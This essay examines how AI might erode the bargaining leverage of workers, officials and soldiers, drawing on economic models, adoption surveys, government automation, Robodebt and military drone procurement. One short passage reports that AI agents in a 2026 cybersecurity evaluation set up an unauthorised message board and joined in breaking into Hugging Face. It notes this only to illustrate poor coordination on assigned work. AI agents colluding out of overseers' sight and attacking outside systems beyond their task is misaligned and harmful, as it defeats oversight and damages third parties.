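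Proposition 5 in the paper gives the general rule for one type of worker and one type of AI. It compares output per worker across every possible mix of the two, with each firm at its best size. If mixed firms produce more per worker than the weighted average of all-human and all-AI firms, firms mix, and employment changes continuously as AI improves. It reaches zero when adding one person to an all-AI firm is no longer worth the lowest wage that people accept. If mixed firms produce less than that average, people and AI work in separate firms. Once AI-only firms are active, everyone has a job until AI firms can produce more cheaply than human firms, and then nobody does.

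As AI improves, mixing can also go from an advantage to a drawback, so a slow decline in employment could end in a sudden collapse. Imas and colleagues stress that these results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts.

### Ministries and armies do not go bankrupt

The model does not cover governments, and the sudden case does not easily apply to them. In that case, a new organisation takes the old one's customers, but nobody can set up a competing passport office, and taxes fund a ministry even if it is inefficient. An army can lose a war to a better one, but wars between great powers are rare, and in peacetime an army that falls behind usually copies its rival. This suggests that displacement inside governments would be closer to the gradual case, in which existing organisations adopt software and reduce their staff over time.

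But a government can decide to close a department, and it can buy services from firms that do compete. The dockyards that Britain contracted out still needed people, but a contractor that processed visa applications using only AI would need hardly anyone. The officials who had done the work could lose their jobs on the day the contract began.

Officials who kept their jobs could lose leverage too. If AI-only firms already handled millions of insurance claims, a minister facing a strike by benefits staff could hire one of them, and the staff would know it. A sudden change in private firms could weaken officials within a year or two, even if their own department never automated anything. Soldiers are better protected because few private firms do work similar to an infantry company's.

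Coordination may matter more to governments than to most firms. Imas and colleagues judge that current AI often beats experts at well-defined tasks but is still poor at working in groups. They cite research in which systems of several AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, and an estimate implying that doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 40 to 60 per cent. They add that this estimate doesn't account for how much faster a group can finish.

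In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation set up an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents coordinated, but not on the work they had been given, and an army could hardly use weapons that behaved like this.

In the model, larger organisations gain more from good coordination, and ministries and armies are among the largest. AI's poor coordination therefore probably protects soldiers and officials better than it protects a freelance translator, who works alone. But it protects all large organisations in the same way, so if developers fixed it, large firms, ministries and armies could all lose this protection at about the same time. This is the best reason in the model to expect simultaneous losses.

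### Why the losses may come apart

AI needs only a computer to do thinking tasks, but it also needs a robot to do physical ones. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) draws the same distinction. On this basis, many office workers and officials would lose leverage before electricians and infantry. A developer can send a new model to a million offices in a day, but each robot has to be built. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about 18 dollars an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below 1 dollar. They add that robots able to match people at every task would need significant technological progress.

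All three groups include people who do mental work and people who do physical work, though. Armies employ analysts and planners, and civilian governments employ firefighters and prison guards. Some members of each group could therefore lose leverage early while others kept it. A government that wants to clear protesters from a square depends most on the soldiers in the street, and how soon robots could replace them is a separate question from how soon AI could replace analysts.

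Cost also affects the order of replacement. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that firms next automate the tasks where human labor is unusually expensive for what it produces. If governments behave the same way, a state that pays conscripts almost nothing has less reason to replace its soldiers than one that has to attract volunteers with good pay.

The two economists' main argument for a slow transition is that production has what they call weak links. Most production needs many different tasks, and a huge quantity of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Suppose a process has two steps, and output is 1/(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the amounts of work done on each. (This is half the harmonic mean, the average used in the lone coder example.) If people do 10 units of each step, output is 5. If AI then does 1,000 units of the first step while people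 still do 10 of the second, output rises only to 9.9. Even an infinite amount of the first step would raise it only to 10.

Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

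Jones and Tonetti apply the idea to American business since 1950. They estimate that 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. In their simulations of the future, growth speeds up for at least 50 years, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

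These figures come from an early draft, and their method has an obvious weakness. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call heroic. Other economists dispute the conclusion. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer growth model by Davidson and others in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

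But slow growth would not protect most people's leverage. In the two-step example, output less than doubles, yet the people who did the first step lose all their leverage as soon as AI can do it. The people doing the second step gain leverage, because output would fall to zero if they stopped. Weak links therefore divide workers by whether AI can do their step, which need not match the boundaries between labor, the military and administration.

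Who keeps leverage depends on which tasks are the last left to people. If these are repairs and street patrols, many ordinary people will keep some leverage. But if they are decisions about what to do, as in Jones's matrix example, executives, ministers and generals may be the last people who can't be replaced. Ordinary workers, officials and soldiers could then all lose their leverage while growth is still slow.

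Some work may stay with people because the law requires it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, leaves this out but suggests that a later version could include rules that limit the automation of jobs such as lawyer and judge. These legal requirements probably protect officials more than other workers, because much of a government's power depends on an authorised person making a decision.

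Approving a decision takes much less time than preparing one. Suppose a law says that a person must approve every refusal of a benefit, a safeguard known as keeping a human in the loop. If AI prepares the files, one official might approve as many refusals in a day as twenty officials used to handle. That official could still delay refusals, but the government would need far fewer officials and could choose the most obedient.

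Other laws encourage automation. An employer who hires people must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions, and Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems carry few equivalent costs. Outside a few professions, the law may currently do more to speed up the replacement of people than to delay it.

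## How fast is AI entering firms and government offices?

Economists can measure part of the diffusion lag by surveying firms and officials about their use of AI. Their estimates of the share of firms that use it range from about a fifth to more than two-thirds, depending on whom they survey and how they word the question.

### One firm in five, or seven in ten

The lowest figures come from the United States Census Bureau, which surveys about 1.2 million businesses in rotation and asks whether each has used AI in the past two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 per cent had, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The figure was 37 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and about 14 per cent in retail. The office company WeWork's analysis of the same survey, cited in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best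 Colleges Ranking* (2026), puts the overall rate at 21.7 per cent in July 2026, up from 17.7 per cent in January.

Estimates of AI use depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which many managers would take to leave out emails and spreadsheets. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* put the rate on that question at 11 per cent and falling, weighting firms by number of employees, and took this as a sign of weak demand. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function. With the same kind of weighting, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 32 per cent between November 2025 and January 2026. AI use cannot have tripled in a few weeks, so most of the increase must come from the change in the question.

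Other methods give higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69 per cent said their firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards, and reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. However, Ramp's customers are not a cross-section of American business. The Census survey also has a weakness, because only about 10 per cent of the firms it approached answered the detailed questions on AI.

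All these figures count a plumber who asked a chatbot to write one letter as an adopter, along with a bank that has rebuilt its call centre. The consultancy McKinsey's 2026 survey asked a more demanding question, whether firms were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of respondents from firms with over a billion dollars in revenue said yes, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, while the share among smaller firms stayed at 22 per cent. It also reports that only 37 per cent of respondents saw any benefit to operating profit.

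### Using a tool and not needing the person

A law firm still needs a lawyer who drafts contracts with AI. She may even gain leverage, because the firm now loses more output when she stops working. Almost no surveys ask employers how long they could operate without their staff, so the closest evidence is how much work firms already let AI do without human involvement.

So far, firms let AI do very little by itself. Two-thirds of the AI-using firms in the Census data said they used it only to help people with their tasks. Bonney and colleagues found that 71 per cent of firms that had replaced some tasks had replaced only a small number. In a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, reported in MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 6 per cent of small-business workers who used AI had it run processes with minimal human involvement. In a European Union survey of small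 and mid-sized companies, reported in dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026), 42 per cent used AI or software that helps to manage staff, but only 2 per cent fully automated the decisions.

Few firms report cutting jobs because of AI. In the Census data, about 2 per cent of firms using AI had done so. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the past three years. The executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

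How a firm uses AI seems to matter for employment. Bonney and colleagues compared firms whose workers used AI for their own tasks with firms that had built it into whole functions, such as marketing or IT, and had spent money reorganising around it. Only the second kind of use was associated with falling employment. This correlation may arise because firms in trouble automate to save money, but it is also what we would expect if reorganising work around AI makes people replaceable more than simply having the tool does.

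Very large employers show a similar pattern. Gallup asked 23,717 American employees whether their organisation was growing or shrinking (Kemp 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). In organisations with at least 10,000 staff that had not adopted AI, 36 per cent of employees reported growth and 23 per cent reported cuts. In those that had adopted it, 30 per cent reported growth and 33 per cent reported cuts. In smaller organisations, employees reported both more hiring and more cuts if their employer had adopted AI.

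### The people who were not hired

Employers can also reduce staff by leaving posts unfilled. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) found that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. This would mainly affect people looking for their first job.

Three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, have looked for these losses in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. In August 2026 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The first version of their paper, a year earlier, reported a 13 per cent shortfall. They found no widespread job losses among workers as a whole.

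Economists disagree about the cause. The decline began in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, but interest rates were also rising steeply, technology companies were shedding staff they had hired during the pandemic, and a tax change that year had made software developers more expensive to employ. The Stanford economists reply that they compared young workers in exposed jobs with other workers at the same firm in the same month, so anything that affected the whole firm equally would cancel out. The pattern also held when they excluded technology companies.

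This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. A firm short of money may stop hiring junior programmers first and keep everyone else, whether or not it uses AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found that by 2024 chatbots had not changed pay or hours by more than about 1 per cent, even in exposed occupations. However, interest rates have become a weaker explanation, because American rates began to fall in 2024 and the shortfall for young workers has grown since. AI probably accounts for some of the shortfall, but nobody can yet say how much.

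Not hiring people affects workers' leverage differently from dismissing them. People a firm never employed cannot strike against it. But a firm that trains no juniors will have fewer experienced staff in ten years, and those it has may be harder to replace, at least until AI can do their work too.

### Officials at their desks

Gallup provides the best direct comparison between the sectors because it asks public and private employees the same questions. The table shows figures for the last quarter of 2025 from Makridis, *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*. The last two rows cover only organisations that had adopted AI.

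| US employees | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI several times a week or more | 25% | 21% |
| Use it less often | 16% | 22% |
| Use it at all | 41% | 43% |
| Say their organisation has a clear AI strategy | 53% | 37% |
| Frequent users where managers actively support AI | 80% | 65% |
| Frequent users where managers give little support | 44% | 37% |

The two sectors' figures are almost equal, but their workforces differ. The private sector includes millions of cooks, drivers and shop assistants who have little use for a chatbot, while a larger share of public employees work at desks. A benefits office is better compared with an insurance company, and in finance 40 per cent of employees used AI frequently, nearly twice the 21 per cent in the public sector. Public employees also include many people who are not administrators, such as teachers, so the share among officials alone could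 be higher or lower. A Hoover Institution survey that asked only about generative AI (systems that produce text or images) found that one civil servant in six used it at least weekly.

Every US civilian federal agency has to list its AI projects, and the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes the total. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 3,611 uses in 2025, up 105 per cent in a year. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a smaller rise because it starts from a higher total for 2024. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses had reached the pilot stage or beyond.

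These totals are a poor guide to how fast agencies are changing. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman said this was mainly because it had changed what it reported. The itemised list can also understate use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies leave off most ordinary commercial software, so a chatbot on 50,000 desks may not appear. An earlier audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), found that 11 agencies had nearly doubled their uses in a year, from 571 to 1,110.

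Government bodies outside the United States also seem to start more AI projects than they finish. Britain's National Audit Office found in 2023 that 37 per cent of the 87 bodies that answered its survey had deployed AI, typically in one or two places. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, reviewed 200 government projects in *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and found that many had trouble growing beyond the pilot stage.

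No survey measures what share of their work agencies have handed over completely to AI, or how many posts AI has ended. The US government lost many staff in 2025, but staff cuts are not the same as automation, and some of them slowed automation. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost 63 people who had been working on AI, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026).

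Agencies use AI partly for work that nobody was doing before. The agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme receives 4 to 5 million claims a day and has about 500 fraud investigators, so each would have to review 8,000 or more claims daily to check them all. The agency uses about 250 AI models to flag suspicious claims. It needs its investigators as much as before, and perhaps more, because somebody has to follow up on what the models find.

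### What slows a government office down

Agencies take longer than firms to buy software. An agency must publish its requirements and invite bids, and a losing bidder can complain to the Government Accountability Office, which has 100 days to decide while the contract is usually on hold. This delay has largely gone for simple chatbots. In August 2025 the government's purchasing agency arranged for any federal agency to get ChatGPT for a dollar for the first year. A system that decides benefit claims is much harder to buy, because suppliers must build it around the agency's own rules and records.

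Those records often sit on very old computers. The IRS is using AI to rewrite programs written in a computer language about 60 years old, which it must do before newer systems can work with the data. A British parliamentary committee reported in 2025 that about 28 per cent of central government's computer systems were similarly outdated. Agencies also struggle to recruit people who could replace these systems. Makridis reports that under 0.3 per cent of public-sector job advertisements mention AI, compared with under 2 per cent across the economy.

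The law treats mistakes by governments and firms differently. A shop that wrongly turns a customer away loses a sale, but an agency that wrongly stops a benefit has broken the law, and the claimant can appeal. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that officials must offer a hearing before they stop welfare payments, and that the decision-maker must give reasons and point to the evidence. Reporting that software gave the claimant a low score would not meet this requirement. Germany goes further and has, since 2017, allowed agencies to issue fully automated decisions only where a statute permits it and the case leaves no room for discretion.

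Small error rates can also create a lot of extra work through appeals. The Department of Veterans Affairs has cut its average time for a disability claim from 141 days to 81, partly with software that gathers evidence for the staff who decide. FedTech reports that the department gets 94 per cent of individual issues right but only 83 per cent of whole claims. At that rate, roughly one veteran in six would have grounds to complain about some part of the decision. The two figures would fit together if a typical claim had three issues and the errors were independent, since 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 is about 0.83.

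Job protections slow staff cuts even after an office has the software. An American agency that abolishes posts must normally give 60 days' notice and decide who stays by type of appointment, military service, length of service and performance. An agency that automates one task may therefore dismiss its newest employees, who may understand the software best.

Some of the delay comes from workers not knowing whether they may use AI. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes surveys of American public employees about to take an AI course. About half had never used generative AI, and 19 per cent of that group were unsure whether they were allowed to. Beginners are more likely to sign up for an introductory course, so the surveys probably overstate the share of public employees who have never used it.

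Written safety rules may slow agencies' adoption of AI less than one would think. Federal agencies had until April 2026 to carry out risk checks on "high-impact" uses, those that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, or stop using them. FedScoop reports that around the deadline several agencies changed their lists of AI uses, and some removed the high-impact label. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) adds that the Federal Bureau of Investigation had completed none of the checks for the nine high-impact uses it disclosed in January. Months later it had 139 approved uses, up from the 50 it had listed. Its chief AI officer named cost as a problem, calling the price "a little steep".

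Laws that require a person to decide may also protect officials' jobs better than their influence. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws a comparison with the court of Tang-dynasty China, where emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers because the regular bureaucracy was slow. The messengers began choosing which reports the emperor read first, and in time they held more power than his chief minister. Niu argues that AI that finds the documents and drafts the decision is in a similar position, while the official who signs it holds only formal authority.

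Niu also compares countries between 2016 and 2024 and finds that those with more capable, more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after adjusting for the size of their AI industries. He suggests that such administrations hide failures better, but they may have fewer failures, and the data cannot be used to tell which explanation is right. His point that an official who approves drafts all day has little chance to notice that something is wrong does not depend on these statistics.

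### Robodebt

In July 2016 the Australian department that ran the benefits agency Centrelink began full use of an automated scheme to recover overpaid benefits, later known as Robodebt. The scheme removed officials from the process altogether. Before then, staff had compared claimants' reported earnings with their tax records, reviewed any mismatches, and asked employers for payslips if necessary. Staff handled about 20,000 cases a year, while the new system sent up to 20,000 letters a week.

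It could do this because it left out the human check. The tax office had only annual income figures, but Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, so the system divided the annual figure by 26. Suppose a student claims benefits while out of work for half the year, then earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for the other half. Her income for the year is 26,000 dollars, so the system assigns her 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including the thirteen when she earned nothing. It then treats her as having hidden income and raises a debt against her. To clear the debt, she has to find payslips that might be years old.

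Robodebt calculated debts by simple division, without AI. A clerk who opened the student's file could have seen within minutes that the record contained no mistakes, but the department had cut out that check. People inside government objected. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The scheme went ahead anyway, and it continued after Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors that they were demanding money people did not owe.

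Appeals did not stop the scheme at first either. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal those decisions, so no court made a ruling that bound it in other cases. Victoria Legal Aid then took cases to the Federal Court. In the first, the department wiped the claimant's debt. In the second, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful, and that month it stopped relying on averaging alone. The next year it promised to refund about 470,000 debts, worth 721 million dollars. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

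It took claimants, publicly funded lawyers and judges more than three years to end it. They were all outside the department, and the government had to obey the judges' orders. Officials inside the department, like the Dutch caseworkers of the 1990s, could object but could no longer hold up a file.

### How far behind is government?

In Gallup's surveys, the share of all American employees who use AI several times a week or more rose from 28 per cent in February 2026 to 30 per cent in the second quarter (Kemp 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*) and 32 per cent in August (Gallup 2026), or about two points a quarter. At that rate, the four-point gap between the private and public sectors represents roughly half a year, and the 19-point gap between finance and the public sector a little over two years. If use in finance grew twice as fast as the average, the second gap would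 represent just over one year.

Civilian government offices are therefore probably one to two and a half years behind comparable private offices in everyday use of AI. The gap could be close to zero, since agencies now have cheap chatbots and some surveys undercount them. It could also be four years or more if Gallup's public employees include many teachers who use AI more than clerks do.

The gap between firms and government in replacing people with AI is much less certain, because neither has gone far. Firms have let AI take over a few per cent of the work at most, and nobody has measured this for agencies. Because of hearings, staff protections and old computers, government would probably follow firms by several more years, perhaps five to ten from the time a private office could do without its clerks. That range is a judgement based only on the delays described here. A government that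 hired a contractor, or ignored its own lawyers as Australia's did, could close the gap in a year or two.

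## How far can armed forces do without soldiers?

An army that wants to replace soldiers with machines has to buy the machines first, and the United States buys weapons even more slowly than its agencies buy software. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a yearly review of the costliest weapon programmes by auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts the average time from the start of a major programme to first use at just over 12 years. Ukraine, which is at war, redesigns some of its drones in weeks.

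### From prototype to mass use

Work on a new American weapon starts when one of the services writes down what the weapon must do. Other Pentagon offices then comment on the draft until they agree. Official guidance allowed 103 days for this review, but GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2021) found that none of the 12 documents it sampled met that limit. AIRC (2024), a research centre that studies Pentagon purchasing, reports an average of 336 days for 20 Navy programmes. Special operations forces have a shorter form, which took 85 days on average. The Pentagon ordered changes to the joint review in November 2025, so these figures describe the old system.

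Funding can take almost two years to arrive after an office proposes a project, according to GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026). The delay gives Congress time to check what it is paying for. But a team that proposed an AI-guided drone in 2024 might not get any money until 2026, when the models and chips in its proposal would be out of date.

Building and testing a prototype takes another one to three years in the Pentagon's joint prototyping programmes. The services took on 84 per cent of these projects in 2023 and 79 per cent in 2024, but a service can take on a prototype without ever buying it in large numbers.

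Small contracts are fairly quick. Federal News Network reports that the median time from requesting offers to choosing a supplier fell from 41 days in 2019 to 32 in 2022. But for contracts over $50 million, GAO found that the median rose by 70 days over the same period, and The Center Square cites an average of 255 days. Equipping a whole army usually takes contracts of that size.

Soldiers also have to learn to use the weapon, which can be quick for one person. The US Army's first advanced course in attack drones, held in Alabama in August 2025, lasted three weeks. A brigade takes longer because it has to practise fighting with the drones, repair them and keep them supplied with batteries.

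Some of these steps overlap, so their lengths don't add up to a total. GAO's 12-year average covers the whole path to first use, which means only that some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. The 43 major programmes that had reached first use took 132 months on average, and 17 that had not yet reached it were expected to take 149 months. GAO (2024) had earlier reported a rise in the average from 8 years to 11, so the process has become slower.

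The Pentagon has a faster route for acquiring equipment that is meant to take five years. It worked for the F-15EX, an update of a fighter that first flew in 1972. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 started with technology that was not ready. For example, after three attempts in eight years at an augmented-reality headset, the army is putting nearly 10,000 of them into storage, according to GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026).

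Faster AI research would not shorten most of these steps. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what might happen if AI sped up science, points out that many institutions have rigid schedules and could fall behind as everything else accelerates. Congress, for example, would still vote on the budget once a year even if AI could design a drone in a day.

### Replicator and its successors

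In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of uncrewed machines within two years. The machines were meant to be cheap enough to lose in large numbers and to help offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other uses to the programme, and Congress added $200 million for 2024. Officials named a few of the models, including the Switchblade 600, a small missile that can circle until its operator finds a target.

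By its August 2025 deadline, the Replicator-1 programme had delivered hundreds of drones, though the exact figure is classified. T. S. Allen, who had run the programme until earlier that summer, said at a Brookings Institution event that "thousands more" were on contract (DefenseScoop, 2025). He also declared "mission accomplished" (Maher, 2025), a much more positive verdict than the numbers support. Supporters think the programme's real success was in changing how the Pentagon buys equipment (The Washington Times, 2025).

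Replicator clearly missed its target, since soldiers can't use drones that are on contract but not yet delivered. But it still went from an announcement to hundreds of delivered drones in two years, far faster than the 12-year average, which mostly covers ships, aircraft and missiles.

The Pentagon's next attempt, the Drone Dominance Program, was faster still. It held a competition that ended in March 2026 and ordered 22,320 small attack drones from 11 companies, to be delivered within four and a half months. By 25 August the companies had delivered 13,440, and only three had finished, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). Ukraine made more than 2 million drones in 2024, and at that rate it would make 13,440 in less than three days.

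Budget requests are growing faster than deliveries. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026, the first year it gave them their own budget section. For 2027 it requested about $54 billion for a single office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Congress may not approve that request, and a purchase this large would soon run into the parts shortage that slowed the smaller one.

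### What Ukraine does differently

Radio jamming largely determines how fast drones change in Ukraine. Most small attack drones send video to a pilot by radio, and when the enemy jams a frequency, drones that use it become nearly useless. Crews then change the radio or antenna, often in a workshop close to the front, and tell the manufacturer what worked. In 2024 Russian units began using drones that trail a hair-thin optical cable, which can't be jammed, and within about a year both sides were flying them in large numbers.

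Ukraine has also removed much of the paperwork for ordering equipment. Units earn points by uploading video of confirmed hits and can spend them on drones and other equipment in a government-run online market. A commander who finds that one model works better can order more of it without waiting for a written requirement.

A peacetime army could copy some of this, but Ukraine tests its designs in combat, where soldiers suffer if a design is bad. The drones often cost only a few hundred dollars each, so a failed model wastes little money. No country could develop a submarine this way. The American delay now seems to be one or two years for small, expendable drones, but it is still about ten for anything large, unless a war forces the government to change its rules.

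### Infantry under the drones

Drones now do much of the killing in Ukraine. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's attack drones failed to reach their targets, which is one reason it needs so many.

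Infantry now often hold a position in groups of two or three, sometimes for weeks, because soldiers in a full trench make an easy target. Drones drop food and ammunition to them. Russian attackers cross the same ground in equally small groups, on foot or on motorcycles. Bad weather makes crossing easier, and in November 2025 Russian troops used fog to hide from many drones as they moved into the city of Pokrovsk.

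Drones can stop an enemy from crossing a field, but an army still needs people to occupy a town and search its cellars. Ground robots are beginning to take over some dangerous jobs. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots in an assault without infantry. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. Most such missions bring supplies forward or carry the wounded back.

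Ukraine probably needs fewer infantry for each kilometre of front than it would without drones. It is hard to tell how many fewer, because a shortage of recruits has also thinned its brigades. Ukraine's government is more likely than any other to know how to replace infantry with drones, but it certainly still needs soldiers. In 2024 it lowered the minimum age for compulsory mobilisation from 27 to 25. In January 2026 its defence minister told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave, and the government treated this as a serious problem. In peace talks a few weeks earlier, Ukraine had insisted on keeping 800,000 troops in peacetime.

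### The people behind the machines

An uncrewed aircraft can need more people than a crewed one. In 2011 the US Air Force told reporters that it needed 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, and about 300 for the larger Global Hawk. An F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100. The drones' pilots worked in shifts on the ground, mechanics looked after several aircraft so that one could always fly, and analysts watched the video.

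Small drones need fewer people each, but an army uses far more of them. A Ukrainian attack crew typically has three or four members, including a pilot, a navigator and someone who attaches the explosives. The Congressional Research Service lists the number of people needed to run thousands of Replicator machines as an open question for Congress. Flying 3,000 drones at once with crews of three would take 9,000 people. If one person could supervise 30 drones, it would take 100 operators, plus people to repair, charge, move and guard the machines. Supervision on that scale requires drones that coordinate with each other, and the Congressional Research Service judges that such coordination will probably take further advances in AI or communications.

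These specialists may hold a lot of leverage. The commander of Ukraine's drone branch has claimed that it makes up about 2 per cent of the armed forces and hits more than a third of the targets. Commanders have reason to exaggerate their own branch's results, but if the claim is even roughly right, losing a few thousand skilled crews would do much more damage than losing the same number of riflemen. Automation would then have concentrated military leverage among fewer people well before removing it.

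Governments are not yet planning for smaller armies. The table gives rounded figures for active troops. They come from official plans and laws, except for China's, which is an outside estimate.

| | Recent strength | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.28 million (authorised for 2025) | 1.30 million (authorised for 2026) |
| China | 2.0 million | No announced change |
| Russia | 1.32 million (authorised in 2023) | 1.5 million (authorised since late 2024) |
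| Germany | 180,000 (2025) | About 260,000 by 2035 |
| Poland | 210,000 (2025) | 300,000 by 2035 |

Conscription is also returning to parts of Europe. Lithuania restored it in 2015, Sweden in 2017 and Latvia in 2023. Croatia brought back two months of compulsory training in 2026. Germany still relies on volunteers, but since January 2026 it has required 18-year-old men to fill in a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve. Its parliament can introduce compulsory service if too few volunteer. France has chosen a paid ten-month voluntary service, which it hopes will attract 50,000 young people a year by 2035.

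Most of these plans are a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a government that fears an attack in five years cannot wait for robots that may take twenty. The plans are therefore weak evidence about what machines will be able to do in 2040. They do show that European states will probably depend on more of their young citizens in 2030 than they did in 2020, which is the opposite of what the argument about simultaneous loss implies. But armies can shrink quickly, and a government that recruited 80,000 extra soldiers because it feared Russia could dismiss them once machines were good enough to replace them.

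### Headquarters before trenches

Office work in the armed forces is changing faster than fighting. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly 3 million staff and troops access to commercial chatbots. By February 2026 more than a million people had used it. Like the usage figures for civilian offices, that count includes anyone who tried it once.

Choosing targets is a better test of whether software can replace people. Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and its use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors and uses AI to help find targets. She reported in 2024 that about 20 people using it could match the output of a targeting operation that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This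 compares exercises with a real war, and better communications account for some of the gain. But even if the system needed ten times as many people, 200 would be doing the work of 2,000. Officers at headquarters might therefore lose leverage at about the same time as clerks in ministries, many years before soldiers in the field.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It does not ban them or require a person to approve each attack, but it requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon can select and attack targets without further human action, senior officials must normally review it before development and again before troops receive it. Some systems are exempt, such as those that defend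 a ship against incoming missiles under human supervision, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed the directive among the Pentagon's commitments. But the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress, because it is the Pentagon's own policy.

In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, over who should set limits on the department's use of AI. Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract worth up to 200 million dollars since July 2025. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to such weapons in principle, but argued that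 current AI was too unreliable to control them. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance, because agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

Pentagon officials replied that they did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, and that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. The second point is a serious objection, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. American governments had previously used such measures against foreign firms. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington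 let a related designation stand while it considered the case.

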